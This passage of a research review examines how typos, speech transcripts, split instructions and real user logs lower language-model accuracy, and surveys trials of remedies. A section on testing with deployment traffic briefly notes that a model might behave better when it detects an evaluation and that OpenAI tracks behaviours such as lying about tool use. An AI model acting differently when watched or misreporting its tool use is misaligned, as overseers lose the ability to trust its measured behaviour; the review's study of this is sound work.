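Hu and colleagues propose that a single cause, the loss of the original question's tokens, explains the drops in accuracy from both speech and typing. Typing "paoer" for "paper" removes the original token, while saying "um, paper" keeps it and adds another. Across 18 edits, the share of original tokens kept had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy, while the share of new tokens was only weakly correlated with it (−0.28).

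The compressed version, which kept 52% of the original tokens and lost the most accuracy, fits this account well. But several of the 18 edits start from the same casual transcripts, so they are not independent evidence, and some pairs of edits don't fit the account. For example, dropping some articles and prepositions kept 94.2% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.15 points, while adding fillers kept 94.7% and lowered it by 2.6 points.

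When the edits changed the same share of characters (15.7%), replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, while swapping or repeating them lowered scores by 2.4. Token loss doesn't seem to explain the gap. Swapping two letters should destroy about as many tokens as replacing one, since "sehets" (sheets) is no more likely to have its own token than "paoer" (paper). The damage seems to depend on whether the original word can still be recovered, which is easier when all its letters are there.

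The results with extended reasoning support the same conclusion. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 164 arithmetic questions with its reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning raised its score on clean questions from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table shows how many points the model lost after each edit.

| Change to the question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letter | 7.3 | 0 |
| Neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
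| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Casual speech, compressed | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning repairs edits that leave the original tokens in place and fails on edits that destroy them, but in their own results reasoning removed the entire loss caused by random wrong letters, which destroy tokens. A simpler explanation is that reasoning helps when the question still contains enough clues to reconstruct the original. "Pads of pazer" almost certainly means "pads of paper", but reasoning can't recover a condition that a rewrite has dropped.

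That explanation doesn't fully account for casual speech, which in principle still contains all the facts. But the remaining loss of 5.5 points is only about nine questions, so a few rewrites that changed the meaning could explain much of it. The experiment is also small and covers one model. In Brittlebench, written reasoning protected Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly against typos.

### An attempt to train the loss away

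Hu and colleagues also tried to train Llama 3.1 8B to cope with speech-like questions. They took the clean questions that the model had answered correctly and trained it to give the same answers to the edited versions. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

Before training, the model scored 60.9% on clean questions and 57.2% on casual speech. Training a large adapter closed the gap by raising the casual score to 58.3% and lowering the clean score to 58.0%. With a small adapter, the clean score barely changed (60.3%), but the casual score fell to 56.5%. Adding training terms that discouraged attention to fillers, or that encouraged similar representations of the clean and casual versions of a question, made no real difference.

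The paper concludes that lightweight adaptation can't remove the harm. One model and a few settings are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the gap was under 4 points to begin with. Still, the result shows why such trials also have to report accuracy on clean questions, because the large adapter would look like a success if judged only by the difference between clean and casual questions.

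### When a recogniser makes the errors

One HIVE test imitates misheard words by replacing up to three words per question with others that sound the same, such as "weak" for "week". This lowered performance by only 0.4%, but the test did not replace number words, so it could not turn "thirty" into "thirteen". Two studies that ran a working speech recogniser found larger losses, although both used synthetic voices.

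In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), Havare, Mittal and colleagues turned written questions about computer code into speech and transcribed them with speech recognisers. The recognisers made mistakes on technical words. "ASCII", a standard for encoding characters, could become "ask key", and in one question the function name "realloc" became "real lock". A search system returned the right piece of code among its first five results for 92% of the original English questions, but for only 87% of their transcripts. Correcting the transcripts with a language model raised the latter figure to 90%.

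When the key term is wrong, a search system has little other information to use. A model that can also read the relevant document has a better chance of recovering. Jung and Choi (2026) tested that case in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*. They synthesised speech for 1,500 Korean questions, added noise at seven levels, transcribed the results with Whisper, and gave each transcript to four language models along with a written passage that contained the answer.

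The models kept around 96% of their score on perfect text when about 7% of characters were wrong, and between 63% and 71% when about half were wrong. The strongest model kept no larger a share than the others, which suggests the noise had removed information that no model could restore. Telling the models that the question might contain transcription errors did not help, and it noticeably lowered one model's score.

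Small errors could still be serious. In one Korean example, Whisper got a single character wrong and changed a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the "first" dynasty. Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer to 53% of the questions with a single wrong character, compared with 73% of all questions in their correct form. Jung and Choi don't report how well it did on the correct form of those same questions, so some of the difference may be because those questions were harder.

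They also tested an audio-native model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which is built on nearly the same language model. It beat the cascade at every noise level, by 0.04 with no noise and 0.11 with the most (on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer). Part of this advantage must come from something other than avoiding a transcript, because on clean audio the audio-native model scored 0.85, while the text model scored only 0.82 even with a perfect transcript. Only the increase in the gap as noise rises, about 0.07, is good evidence that the audio contained something the transcript had lost.

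### Which failures need sound

The table shows what happens to each of the main failures of speech systems when the words reach a language model as text.

| Failure in speech systems | When a person types | When a recogniser sends a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| One sound mistaken for another | Does not occur | Arrives as a wrong word |
| A pause taken for the end | Does not occur, because the writer presses "send" | Arrives as an unfinished request |
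| Very fast or slow speech | Leaves no trace | Arrives only as recognition errors |
| Repeated parts of words | Rare | Often arrives as wrong words |
| Fillers and repeated words | Uncommon | Arrive largely intact |
| Self-corrections | Occur | Arrive largely intact |
| Long chains of clauses | Occur | Arrive largely intact |
| Dialect or an unusual register | Occurs | Arrives with extra recognition errors |

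The first three failures occur only with spoken input. They can still spoil a language model's answer, but the errors arise before the model receives any text, and Jung and Choi's results suggest that a better language model won't correct many of them. In practice, part-word repetition belongs in the same group because speech recognisers turn the fragments into other words, as in VocalBench-DF.

Self-corrections can cause errors in text models even when every word is right. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on single-message tasks. Each message contained a complete task and a proposed change that the user then accepted or rejected, much as someone might say "two bags, no, leave it at four". Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the user rejected the change and 5.7 points when the user accepted it. The models sometimes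 acted on a detail merely because it appeared in the message.

The average combines very different results across models. When a single message included a rejected change, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell by about 2 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by about 1.5, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 79% to 44% on database tasks. Current models share this speech failure, but it seems to be shrinking.

The case is weaker for unusual registers. Speech recognisers do worse at speaking rates that were rare in their training data, and a text model might do worse on phrasing that was rare in its own. HIVE's casual speech did more harm than its prepared speech, which fits this idea. But the casual versions were also longer and had more tangled sentences, and nobody measured how common either style was in the models' training data. In Lacalamita's tests, dialect grammar on its own hardly changed the answers.

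Speech recognisers also invent words when the audio provides too little evidence. A language model can similarly assume details missing from a message and answer anyway. This is most obvious when people give their requirements a little at a time, which is the closest typed text comes to pacing.

### Information that arrives in pieces

Laban and Hayashi give the example of Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. Their split version opens with the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready and mentions the melting only in the fifth and last message. A model that answers after the fourth can divide 60 by 20 and get 3 hours, an answer it then has to abandon when the last message arrives.

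Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 conversations in which the instructions were revealed piece by piece. They tested 15 models on six types of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. GPT-4o mini simulated the user and selected which piece to reveal next. Models that scored about 90% with complete instructions scored about 65% with split ones. The average relative drop across all tasks was 39%.

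Rewording explains little of this loss, since the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. In a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did much worse even when the information was split into only two messages. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

The scoring favoured the split conversations, because a model could answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt. Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed full solutions too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages.

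Laban and Hayashi describe the loss as mainly one of reliability. They ran each conversation ten times and defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. But on tasks marked right or wrong, a model that succeeds in only three of ten runs still gets the maximum aptitude score. A fall from ten successes to three would count entirely as unreliability, so the two figures are weaker evidence about the cause than they seem.

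### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

Newer models still lose accuracy in these conversations, although the size of the loss depends on the task. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also reports losses of at least 31% in the models it tested, before training them to handle such conversations.

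Chen and colleagues tested 414 of the original tasks on eight mostly newer models. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% when the task came in one message to 55.4% when it was split across several. The table shows the scores for each type of task, with one message first and split messages second.

| Task | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 94% / 64% | 95% / 77% | 95% / 65% |
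| Programming | 87% / 75% | 96% / 93% | 97% / 88% |
| Database queries | 91% / 39% | 94% / 43% | 94% / 42% |
| Function calls | 95% / 46% | 87% / 41% | 95% / 51% |

The programming results are encouraging, perhaps because developers now train models on long coding sessions. The database and function-call results look suspicious. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on split database tasks despite differing in strength, which suggests that something in the test limits scores. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model on every other split task, scored best on split function calls. *Found in Conversation* notes that the checker for these tasks requires a strict format and rejects some answers whose meaning is correct. The arithmetic loss of about 30 points is probably the safest guide to how much models still lose on split tasks.

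The results differ for factual questions. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that require several facts into reworded pieces and tested ten models. When the models received the pieces over several messages, without a search step, their average score fell from 23.0 to 19.0 out of 100, a relative loss of 17%. They lost 2.5 of those 4 points even when they received all the pieces in one message, and spreading the pieces over several messages accounted for the other 1.5.

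Rewording lowered accuracy even more when there was a search step, by an average of 5.8 points across seven retrieval methods. Spreading the pieces over several messages recovered 0.6 points, because each message triggered a new search that could find something the others had missed. The loss also varied between models, with GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest, losing 5.4 points and Gemma 4 31B only 0.7. Losing accuracy in conversation is therefore not inevitable, at least for questions with short factual answers.

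### Where the comparison with pacing breaks down

When someone speaks slowly or types a question in several short messages, the system has to wait for information. The language model doesn't detect the wait, but it replies between the parts, and those replies become part of its later input.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models on 48 split arithmetic problems, either with their own earlier replies in view or with only the user's messages. GPT-4o mini solved 69% of the problems with its replies and 90% without them. Mistral 7B solved 6% with its replies and 35% without them, and it often failed because it kept asking for more information after it had everything. Llama 4 Scout improved from 85% to 96% without its replies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

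The facts arrived in the same number of messages in both conditions, so splitting them up can't alone explain the difference. Removing the replies also shortened the text, which may have helped a little. Even so, the result fits Laban and Hayashi's observation that models stick to early answers, a cause that has no parallel in recognizing slow speech.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can solve these tasks but misjudge what the user wants. The high scores on complete instructions support the claim that the models can solve the tasks. Şenol's results suggest that the misjudgement often begins with something the model itself wrote.

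The same problem can be very persistent in longer conversations. In a second experiment, Şenol had models track budgets, stock and similar records over 100 messages. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty messages when the models were given the full conversation, although the questions did not get harder. Accuracy stayed more than 50 points higher when they were given an exact summary of the current records instead. No real system has a summary guaranteed to be correct, so this result is an upper limit on what summaries could achieve.

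In a voice assistant, the two kinds of failure can occur together. If someone pauses before giving the last fact and the endpointer ends their turn, the language model receives an incomplete request and may answer it. When the person continues, the model has to handle both a split question and its own premature reply. The pause then affects even a model that reads only text, and an endpointer that waited longer would prevent the problem. Şenol's method could measure this effect by replaying the same interrupted calls with and without the assistant's early replies and comparing the final answers.

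## Logs of real prompts and trials with real users

Researchers or their models wrote most of the awkward text in the experiments so far. Logs contain what people write when they aren't given a question to ask. WildChat, a widely used public log, has about a million conversations from people who let researchers keep the data in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Seegmiller and Preum compared several ways to measure the distance between collections of prompts, and also used WildChat to test how a change of users affects a model's answers.

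One study used about 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, dated April 2023 to May 2024. It kept only the first message and first reply of each, so it can't detect trouble with follow-up messages. WildChat also records the time of each message and an anonymised IP address, which the study used as a stand-in for the user's identity and rough location.

### Training on one group of users and testing on another

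The LENS method compares two copies of the same small language model. One copy trains on prompts from the group it will be tested on, along with the answers OpenAI's models gave. The other trains on a different group's prompts. Both then answer 100 new prompts from the target group, and GPT-4o picks the better answer or declares a tie.

Seegmiller and Preum divided the prompts by time, type of user and place. For time, they put the prompts in date order and cut them into 12 equal parts. They gave one copy only the earlier parts and the other everything up to and including the part used for testing. For users, they formed eight groups based on when someone first appeared in the log and how many prompts they sent per day. For place, they chose nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

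Pairing these groups gave 192 settings: 64 for time, 56 for users and 72 for places. Fine-tuning three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of the 27 training sets produced 81 models. The table shows the average MAUVE score for each kind of split and how the copy trained on other prompts performed against the model it was compared with. For reference, random samples of WildChat score 0.96.

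| Prompts split by | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's main figure, an average loss of 73%, means that GPT-4o chose the answer from the copy trained on the target group in 73% of comparisons. This is not a fall in accuracy, because both answers in a comparison could have been right, or both wrong.

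The figure also shouldn't be compared with zero, because two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42% of their comparisons. The 44% loss rate for the time splits is barely above 42%. Models trained on older prompts lost only about 7 percentage points more often than they won, although the gap tended to widen as the training data got older.

### Why the losses between groups look too large

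The results for user groups and places are much harder to believe. GPT-4o almost never preferred the copy trained on another group, even though both copies started from the same model and learned from answers from the same family of OpenAI models. Many of the prompts were ordinary requests that either copy should have handled about equally well.

The measured distances don't explain the losses either. By MAUVE, the user groups differed slightly less than the time periods did, yet their loss rate was twice as high. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for the time splits, but the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's.

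Part of the difference comes from the design. In the time splits, the two copies' training data came partly from the same months. For example, a copy trained on months 0 to 3 might be compared with one trained on months 0 to 7, which would draw about half of its prompts from those same early months. The user groups and places had no such overlap, so the contrast between the copies was sharper.

The same people may also have written both the training prompts and the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum kept test prompts out of the training data but don't mention separating the users. They found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, which removing exact duplicates doesn't catch. The 10,000 prompts from a group used to train a copy could therefore include many near-duplicates of the test prompts, paired with OpenAI's answers.

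The published examples suggest a similar problem with places. In both Massachusetts prompts, the user asks for a "vividly detailed" story, and in both Pennsylvania prompts, the user asks for a script about American college sport. A few persistent users could easily have produced such patterns. If so, the test measured how well a model had learned those people's habits, and is weak evidence of how people in Massachusetts write. Testing on users with no prompts in the training data would settle this.

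One of the examples from Paris is in French, although the data was supposed to contain only English. Some of the extreme distance between places may therefore come from non-English prompts that the filter missed.

The order of the two answers may also have influenced GPT-4o, the judge. It was instructed to ignore the order, but the paper doesn't report repeating the comparisons with the order reversed. Order alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the same judge gave fairly even results for the time splits.

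LENS also can't separate style from topic. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and found that later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions, while earlier ones were more casual. But they paired prompts highly typical of the first group with prompts from the second group that least resembled the first group's. That method would show differences even between two random halves of the same log, and they describe the exercise as exploratory.

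The results matter most for someone who plans to fine-tune a small model on one set of customers and offer it to another. They are weak evidence about large chatbots, whose developers can train on many kinds of users at once. Each LENS model learned from only 5,000 or 10,000 prompts. (The paper's total of 4.68 million counts the same training sets again for every comparison.)

### Do benchmarks ask what users ask?

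Logs can also show whether a benchmark covers the right subjects. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared about 6,000 questions people had asked language models with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a climate science benchmark. The users' questions came from the public logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and from a climate chatbot used by the French public. A language model labelled each question by topic, purpose and the kind of answer it called for.

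Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of users' questions. Users asked far more about climate policy and the move to cleaner energy, which the benchmark barely covered. About 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, about 40 percentage points more than among users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with a piece of writing. Most of the benchmark's questions called for a short answer or a choice between options, while users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists.

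The differences in purpose and answer form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at atmospheric science, so topic alone doesn't explain them. Still, ClimaQA consists of graduate-level questions that language models wrote from textbooks, so it would be surprising if they resembled what the public asks. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a high ClimaQA score as a sign that a chatbot gives good advice on heat pumps, but it doesn't show that the benchmark fails at its intended task.

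None of this concerns spelling, dialect or register, and a benchmark that matched users' topics perfectly could still phrase every question like an exam.

Liu and colleagues also found that people ask language models much the same kinds of climate questions as they ask on Reddit. Benchmark writers without access to private logs could therefore use public forums to help choose topics. However, forum posts may not match the style of chatbot prompts, since people may take more care when writing for strangers.

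### Conversations modelled on logs

In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) modeled new conversations on common habits they found in user logs. Language models played the user and the assistant, and people then checked and corrected the results. The resulting benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 conversations with four tasks each, such as checking the weather in several cities or turning search results into slides. The model being tested has to choose the right tools (functions that search, calculate or edit documents) and fill in the right details.

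None of the 57 models tested completed more than 15% of the conversations, mostly because a conversation counts only if the model gets all four tasks right. The best model, a version of Gemini 2.0 with extended reasoning, completed 61% of single tasks. If its failures were independent, it would complete 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of the conversations, and it completed 14.5%. GPT-5 completed 49% of tasks, for which the same calculation gives 5.8% of conversations, and it completed 5.9%.

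Some of the remaining difficulty comes from planning, which a task would require however well the request was phrased. When a task needed several tools, no model got more than 44% right, and the best score was 25% when some steps had to run in order and others could run at the same time.

Other parts of the test are closer to style and pacing. Users often leave out something they said earlier or refer to it as "that one". When the missing detail was several messages back, every model scored below 50%. Models also did worse when the user switched more often between giving tasks, chatting and asking vague questions that needed clarification. Gemini 2.0 completed 78% of the first tasks in a conversation but only 50% of the fourth.

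Yu and colleagues conclude that the main challenge is user behavior, not task complexity. Their results don't establish this, because they also say that conversations with more switches contain inherently harder requests. A stronger test would give the models each later task on its own with the missing details restored, as Laban and Hayashi did with split questions. If accuracy rose to the level of the first tasks, that would show that the conversation had caused the drop.

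The scoring may also penalise some models for reasons that users wouldn't notice. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, and almost a third of GPT-5's errors were redundant tool calls. An unnecessary search takes time but may not make the answer wrong. The strongest models in the published results date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

### When people put the question themselves

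A trial with human users can keep a benchmark's questions and correct answers while letting participants phrase their own prompts. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran such a trial in *ChatBench*, with 650 people recruited online. Each participant saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU on mathematics, physics or moral judgement, and could ask a chatbot anything they liked before answering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and paid a small bonus for each correct answer.

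They also gave the same 396 questions to the models directly, 50 times each. At all three levels of mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. The two models' average scores differed by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone. With users, the gap was 9 points if people went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they first tried the question themselves.

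Chang and colleagues then looked at conversations in which a user got a question wrong with GPT-4o's help, even though GPT-4o had answered that question correctly in all 50 direct attempts. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, so in most cases the user had not simply ignored good advice. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%.

In 69% of the failed conversations, the user's first real message did not closely restate the question. People often asked something related but different, or left out a fact needed to solve a mathematics problem. This supports the evidence from coding requests that missing information does more harm than casual wording. However, GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the trial didn't separately measure the effect of typos or register.

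Users also corrected models' mistakes. With Llama, they scored higher than Llama alone on 44% of the questions and lower on 39%. When people first tried a question themselves, the chatbots helped correct 54% of wrong answers and turned only 10% of right answers into wrong ones. On average, people clearly benefited from using a chatbot, even where they scored lower with GPT-4o than GPT-4o did alone.

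The trial also shows why a simulated user can make a system look better than it is. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, and it rarely reproduced human mistakes, much as the simulated callers in τ-Voice spoke too fluently. Training the simulator on the recorded conversations raised the correlation between its results and those of human users from about 0.4 to 0.63 when testing GPT-4o and 0.65 when testing Llama. But giving Llama the full question already produced a correlation of 0.61, so the trained simulator added little in that case.

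### Failures after the model has answered

People using a model sometimes do worse than the model alone for reasons other than how they ask. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to it and 74% for those without, a difference well within chance.

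The doctors may have asked poor questions, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 on its own. The doctors may also have seen the right diagnosis and rejected it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test either explanation. The result is often useful as a warning about benchmarks, but it doesn't show that models misunderstand how doctors write.

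In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Germany a description of symptoms and asked whether someone with those symptoms should go to an emergency room, see a doctor or manage at home. Participants then read a prepared reply from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again. The researchers had already put the case to ChatGPT in a standard form, so participants' phrasing could not lower its accuracy.

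People were 54.8% accurate before reading ChatGPT's reply and 54.2% accurate afterwards. With Ada's reply, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. So the way a system presents its advice, or how much people trust it, can matter as well as the advice itself. Any trial that reports only the final decision mixes this problem with that of understanding the user. ChatBench separates the two because its researchers also checked what the model had said.

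People sometimes make good use of a model's help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. This comparison doesn't show whether the model would have done better alone, which is possible even when it helps people greatly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models outperformed those without it, but did worse than the models alone on many of the benchmarks.

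### Letting the model ask for what is missing

If users leave out important facts, a model that asks for them should do better. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app who described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. In one version, the user led the conversation. The other four asked the user either standard medical questions or questions that the model chose, then gave a final list of possible diagnoses.

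An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's first five suggestions included the diagnosis a clinician had given the participant. Accuracy was 77.5% for the versions that asked standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues report that interviewing raised accuracy by 27.57% on average. This is probably a relative increase, which would mean the version led by users was right about 59% of the time.

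Because users were randomly assigned, the groups should have had similar illnesses and similar ways of writing, so the improvement must come from what the chatbots did. The obvious explanation is that they got more information out of users. But the basic version had instructions only to stick to health topics, while the others also had instructions to work towards a diagnosis, which could account for some of the improvement. Testing a version that had instructions to give a diagnosis without interviewing the user would separate the two effects.

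The trial's users had a strong reason to answer the questions because the symptoms were their own. Someone who wants a quick recipe might give up after two questions. The accuracy figures also cover only the small share of participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, although Breda and colleagues found that they were similar to the rest in age, gender and weight.

### Tests built from a company's own traffic

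Companies that run chatbots have far larger and more recent logs than WildChat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's researchers use such logs to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They take a recent conversation between a user and an older model, cut it off at a certain point, and have the new model write the next reply. They then count the bad replies across many conversations to estimate the rate after release.

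A random sample of recent traffic contains each kind of input in roughly the proportion that users send it. This avoids the central difficulty in the theory of distribution shift, because nobody has to estimate weights for typos, slang or half-finished questions. The prompts also don't look like tests. A model might behave unusually well if it detected a tidy, handwritten evaluation, so the paper compares real prompts with handwritten ones.

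The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they made their predictions without knowing the outcome. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The company says the technique could measure any property of a model in use, but accuracy would be harder to measure than most, because logs seldom include the correct answer to the user's question.

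Replaying conversations is also limited because the new model replies to a history that an older model helped to write, and the user can't respond to the new reply. If the new reply is a clarifying question where the old one was a guess, researchers can record the question but not whether it helped. Trials such as SymptomAI are better suited to measuring that.

Users' reactions to a reply can sometimes be used to judge it in place of a reference answer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can search those reactions for failures that nobody thought to test for. A message such as "no, I meant the other file" would be a sign of a misunderstanding. But users don't react to mistakes they don't notice, so a search that catches a wrong file name could easily miss a medical error.

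Privacy rules determine which conversations a company can use. OpenAI included only users who allow their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information automatically. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API requests and everything sent to its coding agent Codex. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. According to the paper, its estimates best represent the traffic that remained. The exclusion of Codex matters because developers' terse requests to coding agents are among the least benchmark-like prompts that anyone has measured.

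Removing identities also makes it harder to find out who gets worse answers. A company could still sort messages by spelling or sentence length, but without knowing anything about the writers, it couldn't easily check whether a model fails more often for older people or people writing in a second language.

Outside researchers usually can't see the conversations, and OpenAI published only aggregate results. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether outsiders could apply the same method to WildChat instead, which would let anyone repeat a test and inspect the failures. But the prompts in the version that Seegmiller and Preum used are more than two years old, and they come from people who agreed to be recorded in exchange for free access. Companies could help by publishing how common typos, fragments, dictated messages and follow-up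 corrections are in their traffic, so that others could weight public tests accordingly without reading anyone's conversations.

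## Trials of remedies: training, adaptation at use and cleaning the input

A remedy for awkward phrasing can change how developers train a model, how the model runs, or what text it receives. Developers usually tune a remedy on examples of the problem, so it may help only with similar inputs. The most useful trials for styles nobody has collected therefore test a remedy on a kind of variation that its developers did not use for tuning.

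### Altered and unusual speech

The cheapest way to get varied training speech is to alter recordings that already have transcripts. In 2015, Ko and colleagues trained recognisers on recordings played at 90%, 100% and 110% of their normal speed. A 10-second clip yields two more clips, of 11.1 and 9.1 seconds, with the same transcript. SpecAugment, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, hides random stretches of time and bands of frequency, so the recogniser has to work from what remains.

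Neither method reproduces how people vary their speech. Slowing a whole clip evenly does not add hesitations, and speeding it up does not turn "did you eat" into "jeet".

A comparison in *Listen, Adapt, Better WER* (Lin, Li and Lee, 2022) suggests that training on the right recordings makes a large difference. A recogniser trained on audiobooks with SpecAugment had a word error rate of 6.8% on difficult audiobook recordings and 29.9% on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The best recogniser trained on Common Voice itself had an error rate of 15.4% there. The two recognisers also differ in other ways, so the recordings may not account for the whole gap.

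The Speech Accessibility Project follows this reasoning. It collects recordings from people with conditions that affect speech, such as Parkinson's disease, and a 2025 challenge had teams build recognisers for these speakers. Personalised training adjusts a recogniser to one person's recordings. It requires transcribed speech from each user, and the gains may not carry over to other people.

### Training on several phrasings

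The equivalent for text is to train on several phrasings of each question. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reword the same multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original and both rewordings with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama got all eight orders right for only one or two of the three versions.

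Choi then trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that the same option still fits. The table shows their accuracy and how much it varied across the three versions of a question, before and after training. Choi reports this variation on a logarithmic scale, converted here to an average standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model and subject | Accuracy | Variation between versions |
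|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Llama improved the most, but the test consists of questions chosen because the original Llama answered them inconsistently. Almost any retraining would change which questions it answers inconsistently, so it would look more consistent on this set. Qwen's gains of about 1 point are probably a better guide. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but lost 5 points in accuracy. The same two models wrote the paraphrases for training and testing, so the trial doesn't show whether the gains extend to other ways of rewording a question.

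In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train on paraphrases chosen to expose errors. They first use trial and error to train a small model to write these paraphrases. A paraphrase earns no reward if DeepSeek-V3 judges that its meaning has changed. Otherwise, it earns a higher reward if it differs from other paraphrases of the same question and if it makes Qwen2.5-3B get wrong a question it had answered correctly as originally worded.

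These paraphrases also cause errors in much larger models. After a single paraphrase of each question, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of the SimpleQuestions items (short factual questions) that it had first answered correctly, and DeepSeek-V3 failed on 39.8%. Some of these failures may be due to errors by the judge, because a paraphraser rewarded for causing wrong answers can learn to change a question's meaning in ways the judge doesn't detect.

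Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the paraphrases and tested it on new phrasings of each question, eight from each of four models. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3's phrasings. None of the training questions came from PopQA, the set of questions about people, places and works.

| Share of questions answered correctly | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| In every phrasing | 5.7% → 18.3% | 6.1% → 10.6% |
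| In at least one phrasing | 42.0% → 36.0% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

The gain therefore carried over to another paraphraser and another dataset, although it was much smaller on PopQA. The second row shows that the model could no longer answer some questions, however they were phrased. The trial did not include a model trained on ordinary paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether searching for difficult ones improved the result. The table also omits accuracy on the original wording, which would have directly shown any loss on ordinary inputs.

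### What carries over to new tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, ran a stricter test. They trained four open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. Each dataset came with several templates, or differently worded instructions for the same task. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer.

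Training on many templates instead of one helped the small models most. Llama 3.2 1B's score on its worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36, and Qwen3 0.6B's from 0.31 to 0.45. But several of the methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on its worst template. After every kind of training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance.

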